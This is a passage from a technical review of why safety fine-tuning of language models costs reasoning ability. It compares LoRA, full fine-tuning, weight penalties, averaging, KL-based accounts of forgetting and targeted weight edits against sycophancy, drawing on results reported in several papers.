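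The theorem also depends on training to the minimum. The paper's formula for gradient descent shows how quickly full fine-tuning reaches it. With a learning rate of 0.1, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.0001, each step multiplies the safety error by 0.8 and the reasoning weights by 0.99998. After 50 steps, the safety error is about 0.001% of its starting value, and the reasoning weights keep 99.9% of theirs. Halving them would take about 35,000 steps. Stopping early would therefore protect reasoning even with every weight trainable, and the weights would move a distance of about 1.

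The drop in reasoning performance at rank 64 is consistent with the prediction about excess rank. But the theorem doesn't explain why safety gets worse as the rank rises, and real reasoning and safety tasks probably don't occupy perpendicular subspaces.

### Overlap with the original weights

The first version of the paper compares the direction of the updates with the original weights W. Xue and Mirzasoleiman call this overlap, and one of their measures is

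‖Wᵀ ΔW‖ / (‖W‖ ‖ΔW‖)

which is the matrix version of a cosine. Another is the share of the update's length that lies along the 16 strongest directions of W. They calculate both measures for the directions a matrix reads from and for those it writes to. All four results divide out the update's size. If a part of length 3 in an update of length 5 lies along the strongest directions, the share is 0.6, and it stays 0.6 if we halve the whole update.

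On the 14B model, LoRA's overlap was lower than full fine-tuning's for most types of weight matrix, though sometimes only slightly. This is direct evidence that the two methods change the weights in different directions, not just by different amounts. Some of the difference may come from LoRA's design, since its updates start by reading from random directions, which overlap little with any particular strong direction of W.

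Less overlap between the LoRA update and W might protect reasoning, so the researchers tried to reduce it further. Penalizing overlap during training had little effect. They also removed the parts of a finished update that lay along the 64 strongest directions of W. Removing both the reading and the writing parts made the model less safe, so they scaled up the remainder to compensate.

In the first version, this improved the trade-off between safety and reasoning on AIME and GPQA but slightly lowered programming scores. In the revised version, the 14B model did slightly better on MBPP and slightly worse on HumanEval. These mixed results only weakly support the idea that overlap causes the damage. They also don't isolate the effect of direction, because removing part of an update shortens it and scaling up the rest lengthens it again.

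### Learning and forgetting outside safety

Researchers knew that LoRA reduces forgetting before anyone applied it to the safety tax. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using either instruction tuning on questions and answers or continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens (pieces of words) of ordinary text. They measured forgetting as the fall in average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science. The table gives the average accuracy after training.

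| Training data | LoRA rank | LoRA accuracy | Full fine-tuning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| code, instruction tuning | 64 | 0.509 | 0.414 |
| code, continued pretraining | 256 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| mathematics, instruction tuning | 256 | 0.567 | 0.559 |
| mathematics, continued pretraining | 256 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning when the models learned to program, but hardly less when they learned mathematics. It also often learned less. In instruction tuning on code, LoRA at rank 64 reached a HumanEval score of 0.417 after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning peaked at 0.497. Part of the large gap in the table's first row could therefore be due to LoRA learning less.

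Biderman and colleagues consider it trivial that a model that changes less also forgets less, so they test whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when both learn the same amount. It did for instruction tuning on code, where LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.498 on HumanEval and forgot less than full fine-tuning. For mathematics, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. LoRA's advantage therefore depends on the task, even when each method's learning rate is tuned.

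They also tried two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning, weight decay and attention dropout, and neither reduced forgetting. We can learn little about update size from this, though. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, whereas a limit on update size would keep them near their starting values.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjecture that needless changes in many directions harm reasoning, partly because the stable rank of full safety updates (calculated in the same way as intrinsic dimension) is about 40 to 100 in most layers. Biderman and colleagues also found high-rank updates after continued pretraining on code, but they could produce a similar spread of directions by adding weak random noise to a weight matrix. A high rank may therefore come from many tiny changes that do little harm, which weakens the conjecture.

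### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared how much LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot when both had learned a task about equally well. They trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on a sample of its pretraining text. On MNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning scored 87.5% and LoRA scored between 86.8% and 87.4%, depending on the rank. LoRA forgot less on all six tasks.

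The result reversed at high learning rates. With the rank fixed at 8, raising the learning rate left MNLI accuracy about the same but increased forgetting, until LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. A low rank is therefore not enough to protect a model from forgetting. A higher learning rate usually makes an update larger, so this finding fits the size explanation, although a higher rate can also change the update's direction.

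Shuttleworth and colleagues trace the forgetting to "intruder dimensions". Any matrix is a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are vectors of length 1, called singular vectors, and σᵢ is the strength of the term. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusts the strongest terms of the original matrix, while LoRA often adds a strong new one. The researchers count a singular vector of the tuned matrix as an intruder if its cosine with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a threshold. An intruder can still be a combination of the original singular vectors. For example, an equal mix of 4,096 of them has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

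Low rank makes intruder dimensions more likely. If an update with a Frobenius norm of 8 is spread evenly over 64 directions, it has a strength of 1 in each, but a rank-1 update with the same norm has a strength of 8 in a single direction. If the strongest original term has a strength of 5, the rank-1 update will probably create a new leading term. Matching LoRA and full fine-tuning on the Frobenius norm would therefore leave LoRA with a much larger spectral norm.

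Across the MNLI runs, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.971 with forgetting. But a higher learning rate increases the number of intruders and probably the length of the update too, so the correlation doesn't show which of the two causes forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore multiplied the strength of the strongest intruder in each matrix by a factor λ, without further training. The table shows some of the resulting percentage changes in accuracy on the new task and in the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused.

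| Model and task | LoRA rank | λ | Change in accuracy (%) | Change in forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −33.2 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −11.0 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7 | −13.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0 | −46.5 |

Shrinking the intruder dimensions slightly removed up to a third of the forgetting and almost none of what the model had learned during fine-tuning. Shrinking them more at low ranks also removed much of that learning, which makes sense if a few intruder dimensions account for most of a low-rank update.

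As a control, they shrank an ordinary singular vector of similar strength, and forgetting rose. This shows that forgetting depends on which direction changes, but it doesn't rule out the size explanation. Shrinking an intruder undoes part of the fine-tuning, so it tends to move the weights back toward their starting point, while shrinking an ordinary vector tends to move them farther away. A better control would shorten the whole update by the same distance as shrinking the intruder does. If this reduced forgetting less than shrinking the intruder did, then direction would matter in addition to distance.

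Intruder dimensions can also build up over successive updates. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. The model forgot more of the earlier tasks with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and it forgot the most at the lowest ranks. A developer who repeatedly patches a model's safety with merged LoRA updates might run into the same problem.

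### Forgetting as the norm grows

Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, give a theory in which the norm of the update is central. They treat the words of a prompt as particles that move from layer to layer and attract one another through attention. Their simplified network repeats one attention head at every layer. Under certain conditions, all the particles gather along the leading direction of a matrix V, which determines what each word passes to the others. If LoRA moves the gathering point, later parts of the model receive different inputs. The theory uses this shift as a proxy for forgetting.

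They first add an independent random change of size η to V at each of L layers. Each layer contributes 1/L of the total movement and the random changes partly cancel, so the overall effect is about η/√L. With 100 layers, changes of size 1 have an effect of about 0.1, while changes of size 10 have an effect of about 1. Below the scale √L, the effect vanishes as the network gets deeper. At that scale, the average squared shift of each particle is about

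Σᵢ κ / (2(λ₁ − λᵢ) + dκ), summing from i = 2 to d

where d is the number of dimensions, λᵢ are the eigenvalues of V in descending order, and κ is proportional to the total squared strength of the random change. A change with one direction of strength 4 has the same κ as a change with four directions of strength 2, so the rank makes no difference at a fixed norm.

To test this, the researchers added random matrices to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. As the Frobenius norm of the matrices grew, the model's loss on ordinary text went through the same transition for ranks from 4 to 256. The damage from random changes is therefore predicted by their size rather than their rank.

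For trained updates, the norm still mattered a great deal, but so did the rank. Koubbi and colleagues suggest that training steers updates toward directions where the model is unstable. They measured how well the directions a LoRA update reads from cover the strongest reading direction of V, scaled so that a random update of the same rank averages 1. Trained updates scored consistently above 1, and low ranks scored highest.

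This seems to conflict with LoRA's low overlap in the safety experiments, but the studies used different baselines. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared LoRA's overlap with that of full fine-tuning, while Koubbi and colleagues compared it with the overlap expected by chance. LoRA may overlap with the strong directions more than a random update does but less than full fine-tuning does.

The simplified network also shows why the direction of an update can matter even when its norm is fixed. Let V have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), so the particles gather along (1, 0). Adding 0.5 to the top-left entry leaves that direction unchanged. Adding 0.354 to each zero entry is a change with the same Frobenius norm, 0.5, but it turns the direction along which the particles gather by about 18 degrees. A larger gap between V's eigenvalues would reduce the turn.

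Small changes can also grow as they pass through a model's layers, so an update that does little to the early layers can still have a large effect on later ones. During LoRA training on Qwen3-0.6B, the first layer whose internal representation differed from the original by more than 20% moved from about layer 28 to about layer 16.

### The layers LoRA leaves alone

Standard LoRA may also protect a model because it does not change the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, or the output layer, which turns numbers back into words. Verma (2026) argues in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that full fine-tuning damages both layers.

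The argument rests on experiments that trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Full fine-tuning of a 14B model cut its AIME score in thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering, from 0.458 to 0.222. This drop is much larger than the variation between repeated tests, which had standard deviations of about 0.03 to 0.04. A model of the same size trained with LoRA scored 0.467.

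Full fine-tuning also moved the weights about seven times as far, relative to their original length, so the size explanation would predict the same result. That figure compares a fully fine-tuned 14B model after 200 training steps with a 32B LoRA model after 100, and the LoRA runs stored the frozen weights at lower precision. Full fine-tuning also changed the embedding and output layers less than it changed the attention and MLP layers, and the embedding layer moved about a quarter as far as the MLP layers in relative terms. Verma acknowledges that the runs differ in more than one respect.

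The RoBERTa experiments give some evidence against this explanation. Shuttleworth and colleagues say they trained all the linear layers except the embedding matrix. If that applies to their full fine-tuning runs as well as to LoRA, full fine-tuning caused more forgetting than LoRA even with the embeddings frozen. A simple, direct test would be to repeat the full fine-tuning of a reasoning model with the embedding and output layers frozen, and see whether the AIME score still collapses.

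## Does distance moved predict forgetting?

In the LoRA experiments, longer updates usually came with more forgetting, but the learning rate, rank or direction changed along with the length. If distance itself causes forgetting, then keeping the weights near their starting values should reduce forgetting, and the distance moved should predict the amount of forgetting regardless of the training method. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly outside safety training.

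### Penalties on movement

The simplest way to hold weights in place is to add an L2 penalty to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σⱼ (θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)²

L_task is the loss on the new task and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which costs the same for every weight. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2017, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes it costlier to move the weights that matter most to the old task:

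L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)²

Fⱼ is the importance of weight j. We estimate it by running examples of the old task through the model and averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability the model gives to the answers. For a model that fits the old task well, this roughly equals the curvature of the old loss along that weight. EWC therefore penalizes an estimate of the increase in the old loss, ignoring interactions between weights.

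The two penalties can favour different updates. Suppose a new task needs two weights to rise by a total of 1. The first weight has an importance of 9 and the second has an importance of 1. The L2 penalty favours raising both by 0.5, an update of length 0.71. EWC favours raising the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.9. That update is longer, at 0.91, but its estimated damage is 0.45 instead of 1.25.

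EWC is a soft version of a mask, since freezing a weight amounts to giving it infinite importance. If EWC reduces forgetting more than the plain penalty does when both models learn the new task equally well, then forgetting depends on which weights move as well as how far they move.

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty on Llama-3.2-3B in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025). Their method, LaLoRA, applies an importance-weighted penalty to LoRA's two factors. They trained the model on school mathematics (GSM8K) and measured forgetting on three tests of common sense and science. They also used examples from these three tests to estimate importance. For each penalty, they picked one strength that favoured learning and another that favoured retention. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

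| Penalty | Strength favours | Old tasks (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| plain L2 | learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| importance-weighted | learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| plain L2 | retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| importance-weighted | retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |

At the milder setting, the plain penalty preserved 2.4 points on the old tasks without reducing learning, and weighting the penalty by each weight's importance added almost nothing. This supports the size explanation. At the stronger setting, the plain penalty lowered GSM8K by 6.4 points and the weighted penalty lowered it by only 0.8, with similar retention. The size of the weighted penalty's advantage is uncertain because the three runs with the strong plain penalty had a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

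LaLoRA restrained the most important tenth of the LoRA parameters and let the least important ones move freely, while ordinary LoRA moved all groups more evenly. Plausibly, most training runs include some unnecessary movement, which any penalty removes. Further restraint would then start to block learning unless it spared the weights that the new task can safely use. However, Sliwa and colleagues compared penalty strengths without matching the distances moved.

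Importance weights don't always help. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognize even digits and then odd ones, trying each penalty at a range of strengths. The plain L2 penalty gave a better trade-off between the two tasks than EWC.

### Averaging with earlier weights

Kleiman and colleagues mainly study another way to limit distance, called Sequential Fine-tuning with Averaging (SFA). SFA pauses training at regular intervals to replace the weights θ with βθ₀ + (1 − β)θ, where θ₀ is the starting weights. With β = 0.5, each replacement halves the distance from θ₀.

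Averaging after every step is equivalent to an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent. A penalized step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L_task − ηλ(θ − θ₀). The second term pulls them a fraction ηλ of the way back to θ₀, which is 5% if η is 0.01 and λ is 5. Averaging with β = 0.05 after each step has the same effect if the learning rate is slightly higher, because averaging also shrinks the task update.

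The clearest data on distance come from Pythia-2.8B, an older language model that was trained on mathematics and then on law. Distance was measured as the L2 distance between its weights after the mathematics training and its final weights. CaseHOLD is a test of legal reasoning.

| Averaging during law training | Distance | GSM8K (%) | CaseHOLD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| before law training | 0 | 38 | 19 |
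| ten times | 10.9 | 36 | 59 |
| four times | 24.2 | 31 | 67 |
| twice | 35.4 | 13 | 69 |
| once, at the end | 45.5 | 5 | 74 |
| never | 91.0 | 0 | 76 |

The farther the model moved, the more mathematics it forgot, without exception. It also learned more law, so the smaller moves caused less forgetting partly because the model learned less. Weaker learning can't easily explain the whole difference, because averaging four times instead of once lowered the law score (CaseHOLD) by 7 points but raised the mathematics score (GSM8K) by 26.

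But averaging also changes where the model ends up. They tried a simpler blend, training on law without interruption and then mixing 25% of the result with 75% of the mathematics model. The uninterrupted run moved the weights by 91.0, so the blend lies about 22.7 from the mathematics model, close to the 24.2 of the run with four averages. The blend scored 27% on GSM8K and 42% on CaseHOLD, while the run with four averages scored 31% and 67%. That run learned much more law and preserved slightly more mathematics with an update of nearly the same length, so the difference must come mainly from direction. After each average, training resumed from a point nearer the mathematics model and could move the weights in a new direction to learn the law task.

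A model trained on mathematics and law together scored 40% on GSM8K and 76% on CaseHOLD, yet its weights were a distance of 179 from the mathematics model's, about twice as far as those of the run that forgot everything. The comparison is loose, because the joint model may have started from the original Pythia instead of the mathematics model. It still shows that two models can be far apart in weight space and have the same skills.

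On a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, sequential training at a lower learning rate came close to SFA on both mathematics and law. Lowering the learning rate may therefore provide much of the benefit of averaging.

### Change in behaviour as a rival predictor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) is the most direct test of whether distance moved predicts forgetting. It first compared supervised fine-tuning (learning to reproduce written answers) with reinforcement learning, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use with dozens of settings for each method. Reinforcement learning left performance on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing older abilities.

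To find out why, they needed an experiment cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times, so they built a toy task called ParityMNIST.

1. A network with about half a million weights sees images of handwritten digits. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit. An image of a 4 can be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.
2. They pretrain the network on 500 of these images, with labels drawn at random from the correct ones, and on 500 images of clothing from a dataset called FashionMNIST.
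3. They fine-tune it on the digits alone and measure how much accuracy it loses on the clothing.

Because each digit has several correct labels, networks can solve the task perfectly and still behave differently. Given an even digit, an ideally pretrained network would assign each of the five even labels a probability of 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards all five equally, so it puts little pressure on the network to change these probabilities. One of the supervised runs trained the network to label every even digit 0. If label 0 rises to 96% and the other four fall to 1% each, the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is 2.08, even though the network's answers are correct under both.

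They varied the learning rate, its schedule and the length of training, which gave about 500 results per method, including intermediate checkpoints. For each candidate predictor, they then fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting. The table shows R², the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve accounts for.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| forward KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| reverse KL divergence on the new task | 0.93 |
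| total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| change in weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| change in weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| change in internal activity, L2 | 0.55 |
| change in internal activity, L1 | 0.52 |
| change in weights, L1 | 0.34 |

Forward KL measures the divergence of the old model's output distribution from the new one's, and reverse KL swaps the two. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. All the output measures compare the models only on digits, so the best predictor of how much the network forgot about clothing was how differently it labelled digits.

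Shenfeld and colleagues call the link between weight change and forgetting weak, and say that large shifts sometimes caused no forgetting while small ones sometimes did. I think "weak" understates an R² of 0.58, a correlation of about 0.76. Distance predicted forgetting fairly well, but much less well than behaviour did.

The table also has no row for the plain L2 norm, the default meaning of update size. L1, the sum of the absolute changes, is a poor substitute. The two updates in the earlier example have the same L2 norm, but the one that moves 10,000 weights has an L1 change of 10, and the one that moves 100 weights has an L1 change of 1. The low score for L1 is therefore weak evidence about the L2 version of the size explanation.

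More surprisingly, Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting no better than the spectral norm. If forgetting follows the local expansion, weighting each change by its importance to the clothing task should predict it well. Perhaps many of the updates were too large for the expansion to hold. EWC uses the same kind of weighting, which may be one reason it doesn't always beat a plain penalty.

### Changing the labels

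A correlation can't show that KL divergence causes forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues also intervened on it. For each digit, they calculated the perfectly accurate label distribution closest to the pretrained network's, which means removing the probability on wrong labels and scaling up the rest in proportion. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between accuracy on the new task and forgetting.

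So the target distribution mattered more than the training algorithm. Distance could still be the underlying cause. Labels close to what a network already predicts produce small errors and gradients, so the oracle run may also have moved the weights less. A stricter test would train on the oracle labels until the weights had moved as far as in an ordinary supervised run.

Reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model in KL divergence because it learns from on-policy data, meaning the model's current answers. Keeping only the correct answers gives the fully correct distribution nearest to the model's current one, and each update moves the model toward it. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, repeating this leads to the fully correct policy with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the starting point. The proof assumes that the set of possible policies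 has a convenient geometry, which neural networks don't generally have.

### Sparse updates that come from rounding

Some researchers had suggested that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a small part of the network, which would make it an accidental targeted edit. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the apparent sparsity of these changes to bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so if a training step adds 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02 stored in this format, the result rounds back to the old value.

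Repeating the training in the more precise float32 format produced models that performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. Anyone who counts changed weights to judge how targeted an update is should therefore check the number format first. All the methods also produced full-rank updates.

### Weaker results in language models

On the language models, a quadratic curve based on forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. This fit was weaker than the toy network's, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They report scores for weight distance only on the toy network, so the comparison between weight distance and KL is untested on the language models.

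Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a looser relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average loss on other tasks, including two safety tests. For the two smallest models, they also estimated forward KL from 100 examples. Across 18 combinations of model, task and method, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52 (95% interval about 0.07 to 0.79), which gives an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line.

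Most of the agreement between KL and forgetting comes from reinforcement learning, which had the lowest KL and the least forgetting for every model and task. Chen and colleagues also ran two kinds of supervised training, one on answers from a larger model and one on the model's own initial answers. The run with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six comparisons between these two kinds, which is no better than guessing.

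KL values aren't very comparable between tasks either. Reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzles gave Llama-3.2-1B a KL of 70.6 with no loss on other tasks. Supervised training on general knowledge gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a KL of 3.0, but the model lost 14 points.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained models on new documents instead of new skills. One set of documents contained invented news and the other contained biomedical text. They measured the correlation between KL per token on the training text and losses in instruction following and mathematics.

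| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama3.1-8B | biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation uses only six training runs, so it would have to be above about 0.81 or below about -0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. None is. The biomedical documents also generally caused less forgetting, so there was less forgetting to predict. These results neither refute the KL account nor support it outside the settings where it was first found.

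### Slower training and uneven losses

The same experiments give some indirect evidence that distance moved predicts forgetting. At the learning rate where Qwen2.5-7B learned the most news, its score on a hard mathematics test fell from 49.9 to 24.5, while its score on questions about the news rose from 15.5 to 40.9. At a lower rate, the mathematics score fell only to 45.2 and the news score still reached 36.3. The lower rate therefore avoided about four-fifths of the loss and kept about four-fifths of the gain.

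Padmanabhan and colleagues' lower learning rate preserved abilities, as the size explanation predicts, since a lower rate usually shortens the update. However, they chose that rate because it preserved abilities. Chen and colleagues found a harsher trade-off in their supervised runs, where a lower rate reduced forgetting but never matched the higher rate's score on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

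Penalizing KL directly had mixed effects. With a KL penalty at the higher learning rate, Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.6 in mathematics, barely higher than without the penalty. Qwen2.5-3B scored 36.2 with the same penalty, close to its 37.2 before training and well above its 23.9 without the penalty, but its news score was 7 points lower. The penalty may have been too weak for the larger model.

Neither distance nor KL can explain which abilities a model loses, because each is a single number for the whole training run. The losses were very uneven. After training on the news documents, Qwen2.5-7B lost half its mathematics score but nothing on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning about stories. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that models mostly lost what they had gained in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Across seven benchmarks, the gain from post-training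 and the later loss had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth.

This resembles the safety tax on s1.1-32B, where training on short refusals more than erased the gain from reasoning training. Recently learned skills may lie along directions in which small weight changes strongly affect the model's behavior. If so, a small update in those directions could do more harm than a large one in other directions, consistent with the targeting explanation.

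### Refusals in the model's own words

Safety training has to change behaviour on harmful prompts, so some KL divergence there is unavoidable. Take a prompt that a model refuses 40% of the time, and suppose training raises this to 95%. The forward KL must then be at least

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.95) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.05) ≈ 1.14

whichever weights change. The model reaches this minimum only if it keeps the relative probabilities of its existing refusals, and of its existing harmful answers. Now suppose training also makes it use one fixed sentence for 99% of its refusals, when it previously used that sentence for one refusal in a thousand. The KL rises to about 2.98, and the extra divergence makes the model no safer.

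Training on DirectRefusal, whose examples all use the same one-line chain of thought, forces this kind of needless change. The KL account therefore predicts that refusals in the model's own words should do less damage. That fits Xie and colleagues' result with s1.1-7B, where rephrasing the refusals prevented most of the loss in reasoning at similar safety. Distance might also explain the result, because training has less to correct when the text already resembles the model's own output.

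Training a model on its own words doesn't always reduce forgetting. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after training on a larger model's answers. When Padmanabhan and colleagues had models rephrase the news documents before training on them, Llama3.1-8B's losses in instruction following and mathematics were slightly larger.

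One possible reason is that answers from the initial model are close to its behaviour at the first step, but training moves the model away from them. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Supervised training on these fresh answers matched or beat ordinary supervised training on the new tasks, with little or no forgetting. A safety team could try the same method with refusals while keeping every weight trainable. If this eliminated the capability loss, a mask would be only one of several ways to avoid it.

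### Suppressed or erased abilities

Erasing an ability could require changing many of a model's weights, but a small change might be enough to make the model stop using it. For example, a reasoning model that learns to answer at once could fail mathematics problems that it would still solve if it wrote out its working. If so, a small update could sharply lower benchmark scores, and the distance moved would be a poor predictor of them.

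Some evidence suggests that training can suppress abilities without erasing them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt restored lost abilities. When post-trained models return toward their earlier behaviour, this also looks more like a change of habit than a general loss of knowledge. Pythia's score of exactly zero on GSM8K after law training might partly reflect a change in how it writes answers.

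Other results suggest deeper changes. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, using a score that is 1 when training doesn't change which paragraphs the model represents as similar. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although the two models did about equally well on the new task. The paragraphs were unrelated to that task, so a new answer format can't easily explain the gap.

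For the safety tax, researchers could in principle easily tell the two possibilities apart. After safety training, they could begin each answer with a few lines of the original model's reasoning, or briefly retrain the model on harmless mathematics problems. If most of the lost accuracy returned immediately, the refusal data had mainly suppressed reasoning, and a targeted edit's advantage might come from preserving the model's tendency to reason.

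## Experiments that hold update size fixed

No published safety study appears to have compared a targeted edit with full fine-tuning when both move the weights equally far. Qi and colleagues' random control trains as many weights as their targeted edit but does not fix how far those weights move. That distance can differ greatly between methods. *NormTune* (2026) measured the L1 norm of the weight changes from LoRA and two related methods at rank 256, and all three changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did, especially in the early layers.

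The experiments closest to a direct test fix the size of a change and vary its location or direction. Most compare against a random change, so they test whether equally large changes do equal harm, as the simplest version of the size explanation implies. They can't replace a comparison with full fine-tuning limited to the same distance from the original model. A random change teaches the model nothing, so even if it is harmless, it doesn't show how much untargeted safety training of that size would harm capabilities.

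### Setting a thousand weights to zero

The closest match to a targeted safety edit comes from work on sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, wanted to stop Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from abandoning correct answers when a user disagreed. They set 1,000 weights in each model to zero, choosing them as follows:

1. They collected 512 exchanges in which the model gave in to the user, and 512 neutral ones with factual questions or ordinary instructions.
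2. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on an answer, which is roughly −w × ∂ℓ/∂w. The average over the sycophantic answers is the weight's pruning score. The average absolute value over the neutral answers is its preservation score.
3. In each matrix, they protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores. From the rest, they zeroed the 1,000 weights that ranked highest by pruning score.

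The control edit zeroed 1,000 other weights from the same matrices and the same tenths of the magnitude range. Zeroing a weight changes it by its own magnitude, so the two edits should have nearly the same L2 norm. The match isn't exact, because magnitudes vary within each tenth and the pruning score favours larger weights.

The first two rows for each model show how often it gave in to the user on questions not used to choose the weights. The capability average covers 12 tests, including reading comprehension, general knowledge and programming.

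| Model | Measure | Original | Targeted | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | gives in to a suggestion or doubt (%) | 57.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 |
| Llama | gives in to pushback after answering (%) | 84.7 | 48.6 | 84.7 |
| Llama | MMLU (%) | 57.0 | 57.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama | capability average (%) | 64.8 | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen | gives in to a suggestion or doubt (%) | 51.3 | 29.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen | gives in to pushback after answering (%) | 38.1 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
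| Qwen | MMLU (%) | 67.9 | 64.3 | 67.5 |
| Qwen | capability average (%) | 57.4 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

The choice of weights determined whether sycophancy fell, but it made no clear difference to capabilities, which the random edit also preserved. On MMLU, the targeted edit to Qwen scored slightly lower than the random one. We would expect these results if choosing the right weights lets a small update reduce sycophancy, and the update's small size preserves capabilities. But an edit to about one weight in ten million may change too few weights to do general damage, whichever weights it changes, and the study doesn't compare it with full fine-tuning.

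Shapira and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and instead told the model, in an instruction before the conversation, to avoid being overly agreeable. Llama then gave in only 21.8% of the time, but its MMLU score fell from 57.0 to 35.9, and its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 62.4 to 37.2. Because the weights had not changed, the instruction must have suppressed these abilities rather than removed them.

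### Trained edits against noise of the same size

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability* (Anand, 2026) compared real edits with random noise. Anand edited 1,000 facts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested the model on 174 unedited facts. The edits used LoRA with gentle and aggressive settings, along with two methods that calculate the weight changes by formula: MEMIT, which edits five MLP matrices, and AlphaEdit, which adds a constraint meant to protect other knowledge. As a control, Anand added random low-rank noise to the same layers, matching the real edit's norm in each layer.

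The main test measured whether the model was still more confident in its correct decisions than in its wrong ones. The model saw a passage that agreed or disagreed with its memory and chose between two answers. Anand ranked these decisions from most to least confident, calculated the running error rate after each one, and averaged those rates. Suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong. The average is 0.06 if the mistake is its least confident decision (error rates of 0, 0, 0 and 1/4) and 0.52 if the mistake is its most confident (1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4).

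| Edit | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| noise of matched norm | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.0054 |
| gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.1067 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.1024 |
| aggressive LoRA | 0.6100 | 39.23 | 0.1241 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.1636 |

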